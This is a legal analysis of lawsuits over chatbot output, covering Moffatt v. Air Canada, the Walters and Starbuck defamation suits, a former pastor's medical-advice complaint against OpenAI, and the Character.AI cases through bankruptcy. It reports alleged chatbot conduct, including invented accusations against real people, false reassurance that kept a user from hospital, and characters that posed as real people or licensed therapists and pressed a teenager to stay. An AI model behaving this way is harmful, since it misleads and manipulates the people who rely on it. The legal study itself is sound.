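Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower rate by sending a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it accepted no such claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

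Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case and treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. As Rivers explains in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and made a careless misstatement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

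The duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer, and the airline's web page showed that the chatbot was wrong. On carelessness, Air Canada mainly argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other, so he found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

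Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, "in effect", that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That theory is Rivers's interpretation, though people often attribute it to the airline. Taken literally, the airline's argument was broader, since it would also have excused the company for what its human staff told customers. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website.

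He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The award seems to be C$10 too low. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but the calculation starts from C$1,630.36.)

The decision has very little legal authority. The tribunal hears small claims, works informally and may accept evidence that a court would exclude. Rivers decided the case on paper, without a hearing, and his decision binds no court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on its contract terms without supplying a copy. Low (2024), replying to Hedley, asked what the terms were and whether they would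 have been enforceable against a consumer.

The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the software may have had little in common with a modern language model. Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without hearing how the airline had tested the chatbot. That seems fair when an airline misstates its own refund policy, which it could easily have checked. Such a finding would be much harder to defend for a model that answers questions about everything. In 2025, a Georgia judge took a different approach in a case about a model of that kind.

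### Disclaimers and fault in two defamation cases

Defamation is a false statement to a third party that damages someone's reputation. The plaintiff in a chatbot defamation case is the person the answer describes, who, unlike Moffatt, is usually not the user. These cases matter here because they contain the fullest judicial discussion so far of what effect a company's warnings have and when the company is at fault for a false answer.

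In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it, the ABA Journal reports. After more questions, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, was accused of embezzling its money. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl found that ChatGPT had made up the accusation. He never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

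In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the suit. Its one-paragraph *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI. She held that the answer was not defamatory, that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters could recover no damages.

On the first point, the test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably have understood the statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025). Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and he knew that his version's data cutoff came before the lawsuit. He had also seen several warnings. In its brief, OpenAI quoted the one below the text box: "ChatGPT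 may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

Walters argued that OpenAI had been careless to release a product it knew would make false statements. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however hard it had tried to prevent them. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters called no witness to contradict this. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

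Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much. He points out that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough, all lawsuits of this kind will fail. He also sees a problem in judging care by industry standards, since OpenAI is large enough to set them. AEI views the ruling more favourably, arguing that it encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. The law firm Benesch attributes the finding on defamatory meaning to the disclaimer, but in the passages Goldman quotes from the ruling, the court also relies on what Riehl himself knew. A landlord who has never caught a chatbot inventing anything might well believe a similar answer about a prospective tenant, despite the same warning.

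In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed a stronger case to proceed, a defamation suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. In December 2023 Starbuck discovered that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini that month. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. His suit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI made after those letters, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of them is true. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*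 (2026), he had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and then dropped the case.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google relied heavily on the Walters ruling, but Judge Meghan Adams did not follow it. Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement, so it does not matter at this stage whether Starbuck can name someone who did. Cason had also ruled on evidence, including evidence of the warnings Riehl had seen, whereas Google was asking Adams to assume that its disclaimers had reached the relevant users. Starbuck's complaint did not mention the disclaimers, and nobody had shown what they said, how prominent they were or who had seen them, so she left the question for later.

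The two plaintiffs also made different arguments about fault. Walters could not show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the answer Riehl received. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem and it did nothing. Adams had not seen Starbuck's letters, so he did not know which falsehoods they listed. But Delaware's test at this stage is whether success is possible, and the letters could have listed the falsehoods at issue.

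Some of Starbuck's other allegations came from the chatbot. It allegedly told him that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while relying on its confessions. Adams accepted the allegations for now because rejecting them would have required an inference against the plaintiff. They are unlikely to survive closer examination, because a language model generally has no access to its makers' motives or other users' conversations, and it will often produce a confession if a user presses for one. Google had also conceded, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not settle that question either.

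The outcomes differ mostly because of timing, since Walters had also defeated a motion to dismiss. But the point about notice could still matter after the early stage. Nobody can predict every false sentence a model will write, but once someone has reported a particular falsehood, the company can try to block it, and a jury can judge whether it tried hard enough. The same reasoning would help a user who followed bad advice. If an app company had already received complaints that its characters told people to stop taking lithium, it would have difficulty arguing that the next such message was unforeseeable.

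### The pastor's suit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in July 2026. The following account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it.

Winters fell ill in 2022 and saw several doctors, who largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he was diagnosed with a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis. He began using ChatGPT that June, at first for geography, politics and Bible study, with an occasional general question about his conditions. In October he asked why his thigh kept going numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025, when he asked about a prostate test, it interpreted the result without advising him to see a doctor, asked whether the result was his own and offered to help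 with a treatment plan. Advice to seek medical care became rarer as the conversations grew longer. In April OpenAI updated ChatGPT's memory so that it drew on past conversations automatically.

ChatGPT told Winters that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. When he had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it advised him to stay in his recliner and avoid much movement. It said his condition would not count as serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. A couple of weeks later, he asked whether he should go to hospital about tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT replied that it was very likely minor and added that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs.

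The line about God was meant to reassure him through his faith, so it fits the definition of manipulation better than that of bad advice. But the harm came mainly from statements about his body that were either right or wrong. Those statements may have harmed him in two ways. His doctors said that immobility had probably brought on the clots, and he says he kept still because ChatGPT told him to. He also says its reassurance kept him from seeking help when the clots first caused pain. OpenAI can answer that a man with dizzy spells might have stayed in his chair anyway, and that the doctors blamed the immobility and not the chatbot. To show that the delay harmed him, he will need a medical expert to explain what a hospital could have done if he had arrived some hours earlier.

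ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) counts eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, practising medicine without a licence and negligence by Altman personally. Besides money, Winters wants the court to order that ChatGPT end conversations automatically in medical emergencies and refuse to diagnose, and that OpenAI destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. The court has grouped the case with other suits against OpenAI, including the one over the student's overdose. According to Bloomberg Law, the student's family alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug, and suggested that he could add Benadryl.

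Research published since Winters's illness shows that such mistakes are common. ArentFox Schiff summarise a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. People who used chatbots to work through medical scenarios chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with an ordinary web search. The chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers gave them the full clinical details. Much of the trouble arose because users left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them. A company could use this finding to blame the user, but less easily in this case, because Winters had uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. A Mount Sinai evaluation found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

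The claim for failure to warn requires proof of what OpenAI knew or could have known in July 2025, which neither study provides. To prove this, Winters relies on OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, which acknowledged a risk of "emotional overreliance". This helps him, but it concerns attachment to the chatbot more than medical error. OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 that a newer model made far fewer factual errors about health may also help him. California does not let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases since 1974.

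### What a user must show about reliance

Some claims, such as negligent misrepresentation, require the plaintiff to have reasonably relied on a false statement. Under California's standard jury instructions, a plaintiff relied on a statement if it substantially influenced their decision and they would probably have acted differently without it, even if they also had other reasons. Jurors consider the plaintiff's own intelligence, knowledge, education and experience when judging whether the reliance was reasonable. It is not reasonable for anyone to rely on a statement that is preposterous or that they could see was obviously false.

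Winters has good evidence that he relied on ChatGPT, because he asked it whether to go to hospital and then stayed at home. It is less clear whether his reliance was reasonable. He has two master's degrees, his family urged him to get medical care, and ChatGPT had once told him to consult a professional. But he had spent years with doctors who did not explain his symptoms, and ChatGPT gave detailed answers that seemed to take his records into account. A layman could not easily tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

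ArentFox Schiff do not mention misrepresentation among his claims, and he may have left it out deliberately. A plaintiff who claims defective design or missing warnings does not have to prove reasonable reliance as a separate element. OpenAI can still argue that he was careless, but that would normally only reduce his damages, whereas a finding that his reliance was unreasonable would defeat a misrepresentation claim.

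A general warning that the model makes mistakes likewise helps a company more against a misrepresentation claim than against a design claim. OpenAI's terms, AEI notes, tell users not to treat its output as their only source of factual information. In a misrepresentation claim, that is strong evidence that the user should have checked, especially if checking was easy and nothing urgent was at stake. Moffatt won even though the correct rule was one click away, but Air Canada had apparently not warned anyone that its chatbot might be wrong. The warning counts for less in a design claim because American product law generally requires a manufacturer to remove a danger if it reasonably can, not just warn of it. OpenAI has also relied on its terms of use in suits over users' deaths, but some of the plaintiffs are relatives who never agreed to those terms.

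A general warning also applies equally to every answer, so it does not help a user recognise the wrong one. Riehl could check ChatGPT's summary against the lawsuit itself, but Winters would have had to see a doctor, which ChatGPT was telling him he did not need to do. If he is right that the specific advice to consult a professional became rarer as he grew more dependent, his protection weakened as his need for it increased. The general warning should therefore not be enough to defeat his case, though it could reduce what he recovers. No court is known to have decided the point in a suit over physical injury from a chatbot's advice.

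The claim about practising medicine without a licence partly avoids this problem. If the law forbids an unlicensed person to diagnose patients, a notice that the diagnosis may be wrong is no excuse. But legislatures wrote the older licensing laws for human practitioners, and California's new rules on AI that poses as a licensed professional took effect only in January 2026, after Winters fell ill. The insurer Nippon Life makes a similar argument about legal advice. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports its allegation that ChatGPT helped a woman named Dela Torre to attack a settlement she had already agreed to. According to the National Law Review, Nippon Life also alleges more than 44 meritless filings and that ChatGPT told her that her own lawyer's correct advice was meant to gaslight her. Nippon Life was her opponent and never relied on ChatGPT, so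 a warning to users does little to protect OpenAI from the insurer's claim.

### A company's own voice and a model that answers anything

Air Canada put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its services. It had written the refund rule, so it knew the right answer and could have tested the chatbot against it. Its customers had no better source than the airline. It is therefore reasonable to treat the chatbot's answer as the company's statement, and other courts are likely to reach the same result even though Rivers's decision does not bind them. A shop or bank with a customer service chatbot should expect to honour what it says about prices and refunds, unless the answer is so generous that no sensible customer would believe it.

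OpenAI is in a different position when someone asks ChatGPT about a lawsuit in another state. It does not present the answer as its own view, has no special knowledge of the subject and cannot check every reply in advance. Its position is close to that of the publisher in the mushroom case, who had no duty to verify the book, which is why Cason would not treat every error as negligence. The comparison weakens when the developer's product invites a user to upload his medical records, stores them and writes him a treatment plan. The developer then knows what kind of question the user is asking and what could happen if the answer is wrong, and it can test for the dangerous mistakes even if it cannot prevent all the others.

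A developer's own marketing can also move it closer to Air Canada's position. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health specifically for questions about health, though it says the service supports medical care and does not replace it. The companion app's advertisement in the invented case is weaker evidence of this kind, because it promised a caring friend and not accurate information about lithium.

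## The Character.AI cases, 2024 to 2026

Most people use Character.AI for companionship or stories rather than factual information, so negligent misrepresentation is of little use to a family that blames the app for a death. Megan Garcia, the first parent to bring such a case, sued mainly over the app's design. Her suit led to a detailed ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product and who besides its maker may be liable. The parties settled in January 2026, and the company filed for bankruptcy that October.

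### Sewell Setzer and his mother's complaint

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees also warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway took this history from Garcia's complaint. No court has tested the allegations.

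Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, suspected social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told Daenerys he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

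Garcia sued the company, both founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in October 2024. According to Tech Policy Press, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She dropped her claims against Alphabet at a hearing in April 2025. In May, Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim and let the others proceed, after declining to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage.

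### Where design ends and expression begins

Strict product liability requires a product. The summary of the law that Florida follows gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Earlier judges had refused to treat the ideas in games as products, and judges had disagreed about social media. A California state judge had found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge there had accepted that some functions of social media platforms could support product claims. Conway discussed a 2022 Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than an idea it conveyed.

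Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. The sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide were content. The design allegations were that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate people by stuttering, writing "uhm" and showing dots as if someone were typing. Conway held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

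Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reads the order as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to apply product law to software. Garcia's lawyers went further in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), describing the central issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. But Conway's holding concerns the app, and a complaint that the model should have written different sentences may well be about expression.

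Her distinction is more convincing than her explanation of it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the alleged design defects. But a chatbot cannot produce any sentence without its design, so taken literally, this reasoning would turn every complaint about content into one about design. It works well for age checks, because an effective check would have kept Sewell out of every conversation, whatever the characters wrote. It is weaker for the human mannerisms, because a character that never stuttered could have sent him the same messages, though he might have found them easier to dismiss.

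A harder example is a character that begs the user to stay whenever he tries to leave. Sewell's conversations included something close to this, when Daenerys asked him to stay faithful to her and not to encourage other women. Begging like this is manipulative because it exploits the user's attachment without giving him a reason to stay. The plaintiff would accurately describe it as a device for keeping people in the app. The company would answer, also accurately, that lovers in plays and novels beg each other to stay, and that it could fix the supposed defect only by changing what its characters say.

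Evidence about where the behaviour came from could settle the matter. If a user created a jealous queen and no other character begs, the plea belongs to that character and is best treated as expression. If maths tutors and drill sergeants beg too, their character descriptions don't explain it, and the cause is probably the company's training or its standing instructions. A plaintiff's case would be stronger still with records showing that engineers had measured how pleas affected the length of conversations and kept them because they made conversations longer. Garcia alleged that characters created by users rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, so this kind of evidence is worth looking for.

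When unrelated characters beg users not to leave, the begging should therefore count as a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous. The company could still object that the remedy would censor dialogue, so a careful plaintiff would also propose changes that leave the dialogue alone, such as ending the session when the user says goodbye or sending no notifications until the next day. These changes would not fix the whole problem, because the wording itself is the most manipulative part of the feature.

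### Whether a chatbot is a service

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. A company runs a chatbot on its own servers and changes it often, and the chatbot composes each reply for one person on request. In these respects, a chatbot is more like a tutor than a manufactured good. The law generally judges tutors, doctors and lawyers by whether they took reasonable care, because even a careful professional sometimes gives bad advice. Strict liability applies even when a defendant has taken reasonable care, and Judge Cason had a similar concern about it in Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI.

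But strict liability developed for goods that a maker sells in large numbers to people who cannot inspect them. A chatbot app fits that description, since millions of users receive the same basic design and cannot see how the company trained the model. The newer American summary of product law defines a product as tangible property, but also includes things such as electricity when people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible property. Frequent updating also supports treating the app as a product, since the company can correct a defect for every user at once. The service argument fits individual replies better than features that every user gets, so Conway's distinction seems right in outline.

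OpenAI made the broader argument in 2026 when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Conway's order does not bind the judge in those cases. Even if that judge agrees with OpenAI, the two rulings might be consistent, because a missing age check is unlike the contents of the mushroom encyclopedia in a way that factual information is not.

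The distinction between product and service also matters less than both sides' efforts might suggest, because the maker of a chatbot can still be liable for negligence if the chatbot is a service. The plaintiff then has to prove carelessness, which is harder and usually requires internal documents, but a family that can show a company ignored its own warnings may not need strict liability.

### Duty, warnings, deception and distress

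Florida law does not usually make anyone responsible for another person's suicide without a special duty, such as the one a hospital owes to a confined patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell. She argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but cited no legal authority. Conway found a duty under Florida's more general rule that people whose activities create a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk, and noted Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers.

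This is the most useful part of the order for other plaintiffs in Florida, because it does not require them to show that a chatbot company is like a therapist. It also differs from *James v. Meow Media*, where the judges thought the game makers could not have foreseen such an idiosyncratic reaction. Garcia could point to warnings from Google's own employees about how people respond to conversational models.

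Conway also allowed a claim of negligence per se, which uses the breach of a safety statute as proof of negligence. The statute makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online with reason to believe a child under sixteen is watching. Neither side had properly argued whether written role-play with a chatbot qualifies, so this part of the order offers little guidance. A prosecutor would also have to show that somebody acted intentionally.

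In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that if she had known of the app's dangers, she would have kept Sewell off it and looked for other help. The defendants replied that she had not said she usually monitored his technology or read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required a complaint to include such a history. The point could have mattered a great deal at trial, because a Florida plaintiff loses this claim if she did not read the warning or already knew the risk. Garcia had some good evidence that she and her husband would have acted on a clear warning, since they had taken Sewell to a therapist and removed his phone. Until August 2024, the app was rated as suitable for children aged twelve and over.

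For the consumer protection claim, Garcia had to identify the deception precisely and show it affected Sewell. She alleged that many characters, when asked, insisted they were real people, and that others claimed to be mental health professionals. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, quotes its marketing claim that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Sewell believed in Daenerys. Garcia had not alleged that he believed the therapist character held a licence, so the order relies on the human-like design rather than the false credentials. A user who followed a fake therapist's advice could base a stronger argument on the credentials, provided the complaint states what he believed.

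Conway also allowed Garcia to pursue a claim for unjust enrichment, which is a claim to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for a defendant to keep. Sewell had paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, and Garcia alleged that the company used his data to hold his attention and train its models. The defendants said he had received the app's features in exchange. Conway declined to decide without evidence whether those features were adequate compensation for his personal data.

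Garcia lost only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and she could not amend it. Conway had written in an earlier case that the required "outrageous" conduct typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's interactions took place through electronic devices. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, not at Garcia, his mother, who was not present when it happened.

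Conway's reason about physical contact matters more for other cases, because a chatbot can never touch anyone. If other Florida judges apply the same approach, even a surviving user would find it very hard to win such a claim, although this tort seems well suited to deliberate cruelty towards a vulnerable person. Other judges need not treat contact as essential, since Conway wrote only that the tort "typically" requires it. The plaintiff would also have to prove that someone at the company acted intentionally or recklessly.

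### Google and the founders

Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and was only an investor and supplier. Conway allowed two theories of liability against it.

On the first theory, Google made a component of the app. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially took part in building the component into the finished product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway said it would not be enough that the founders had used technology Google had made public that was similar to LaMDA. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised processors Google supplied from May 2023.

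The processors are weak evidence of the participation the test requires. Conway cited a case in which a manufacturer helped a car company design seats for its vehicles but did not substantially participate in integrating them. Renting out computing power seems even more remote. The allegation about shared technology is much stronger, and evidence about whether the founders took any of Google's private work with them might have decided the claim. The model firm in the invented case is in a worse position than Google was, because nobody would dispute that it supplied the model.

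The second theory was that Google aided and abetted a wrong by Character Technologies. Garcia had to allege that Google gave substantial help and actually knew of the wrong, not just that it carelessly failed to notice. Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. Conway answered that those platforms were open to everyone, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. She inferred Google's knowledge from its internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. But Google could know that its own unreleased model was risky without knowing that another company had put a defective app on the market, so Garcia would have needed better evidence at trial.

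The founders first argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded this under the usual rules but relied on an exception for shareholders who dominate a company so thoroughly that it has no real independence, and use it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that injures the plaintiff. Her complaint said that Shazeer and De Freitas had personally written much of the model's code and had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules. They had then returned to Google in August 2024 under a $2.7 billion licensing deal that allegedly left "a shell of a company" behind.

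Conway thought these allegations might "conceivably" support the exception. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence on the court's jurisdiction and allowed the founders to raise the objection again after 90 days. The claims against the founders could go forward, as Tech Justice Law Project said, but Conway had not decided whether a Florida court could hear them or whether the founders were liable. A plaintiff can avoid much of this difficulty by suing founders where they live, as families suing OpenAI in California have done with Sam Altman.

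### The settlement

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms.

The settlement ended the case before any appeals court had reviewed Conway's order, which the company could not appeal before a final judgment without permission. The settlement sets no precedent, and nobody can cite it as a finding that Character.AI was defective or that Google helped to make it.

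Both sides had good reasons to settle. A company facing several similar suits gains from settling the one most likely to produce a harmful appellate ruling, even if it pays more than that suit alone is worth. A bereaved family may not want to spend years establishing a rule for other people. Goldman warned in 2025 that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases end. The settlement neither confirms nor refutes this, because she presumably received something of value but no jury heard her evidence.

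### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells its business. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company has debts of more than $50 million and also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Goldman had mentioned the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers would "extinguish the AI industry". This bankruptcy is poor evidence for that, because running a language model for more than 20 million monthly users is expensive even without lawsuits.

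Disney agreed to make the opening bid, which sets a minimum price for other bidders. It offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of the company's own legal claims. Because Disney did not want the app, the company sought a separate buyer for everything else, including the app, the brand and the user base (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

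Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for conditions on any sale. These included age checks that do not rely only on a user's stated birthdate, safeguards for users in crisis, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The judge indicated he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules. The standard contract for buyers, filed in November, contained none of the states' conditions.

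In mid-November a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the app and related assets. It won them at auction with a bid worth over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs is a new company that belongs to an investment fund, Octave Fund I. Disney won its licence at the original price. Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

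### What the bankruptcy means for injured users

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company that files. A family that had refused to settle in January would have had to stop its suit against Character Technologies in October, even if the trial was close. The halt does not normally protect other defendants, so a suit against Google or the founders could continue. States can still enforce their consumer protection laws, but they cannot collect money penalties outside the bankruptcy process.

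An injured person must file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. If the claim is for personal injury or death and the parties cannot agree on its value, an ordinary federal court holds the trial, not the bankruptcy judge. Even a successful claimant usually receives only a fraction of the award, because lenders with a right to particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain other priority debts. Ordinary creditors share the remainder in proportion to what the company owes them.

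The two winning bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's reported debts even before it pays its lawyers and bankers. If, hypothetically, $20 million remained for ordinary creditors with valid claims of $80 million, a family with a $4 million award would receive $1 million. Any part of the January settlements that Character Technologies still owed in October would probably shrink in the same way, though a family could still collect the full amount that Google itself had promised to pay.

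Claimants will also have difficulty suing the buyer. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which usually allows a buyer to take over a business without its past liabilities. In a 2003 case about the airline TWA, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware applied this rule to employees' discrimination claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs' November contract requires an explicit court finding that Smirks and Pangs has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.ai before the sale closes.

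Such a finding would not cover what the buyer does afterwards, and personalisation makes it hard to separate the buyer's conduct from the previous owner's. Adult users' accounts and chat histories will pass to the buyer so that their conversations can continue. If a user confided a fear in 2025 and a character exploits it in 2027, the buyer, which will be operating the app by then, should not escape liability just because the fear was disclosed under the previous owner. The buyer will presumably argue otherwise, and the wording of the judge's order could matter.

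The order also may not bind everyone. A harmed teenager may not connect the harm with the app for years, and she cannot object to a sale she has never heard of. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York held that General Motors' bankruptcy sale did not bar certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the owners had not received proper notice. Character.ai published its notice on its blog, but a court might expect more for children whose accounts the company could identify.

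The sale also puts evidence at risk. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under eighteen to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but the data includes conversations that may be the only proof of what a character told a child. If the company winds down and deletes them, families could lose cases against Google or an insurer as well. They have good reason to ask the bankruptcy judge to order the company to preserve the records, even though the states want users to be able to delete theirs.

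### Who can pay

Google is the obvious remaining source of money, but in Florida it might owe much less than the full amount. The state has largely abolished joint and several liability, so each defendant in a negligence or product case generally pays only its own percentage of the damages. If a jury awarded $10 million and found the app company 70% responsible and Google 30%, Google would pay $3 million. The family would have to seek the other $7 million in the app company's bankruptcy. The Future of Life Institute's draft bill would avoid this by allowing joint and several liability.

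The founders may be wealthy, but a plaintiff must connect them personally to the wrong. The bankruptcy does not automatically protect them, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case about Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, that a reorganisation plan cannot release people who are not themselves bankrupt from claims unless the claimants consent.

Much of the $2.7 billion from the 2024 deal with Google reportedly went to shareholders. The bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover payments that a company made for less than fair value, if the company was insolvent at the time or the payments left it with too little money to operate. The federal rule covers the two years before the filing, and the company announced the deal about ten weeks before that period began. State laws, which the estate can also use, commonly go back four years. It would be difficult to prove that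 the company met either condition in August 2024, but creditors should still check whether the legal claims included in Disney's purchase affect their chance of recovering anything from former shareholders.

When a company is bankrupt, its liability insurance can be worth more to an injured person than its remaining assets. Bankruptcy judges often let a halted lawsuit proceed so that the plaintiff can establish the company's liability and collect only from its insurer. But a chatbot company's policies may leave gaps. General liability insurance usually covers bodily injury from accidents, while policies for technology firms' professional mistakes often exclude bodily injury.

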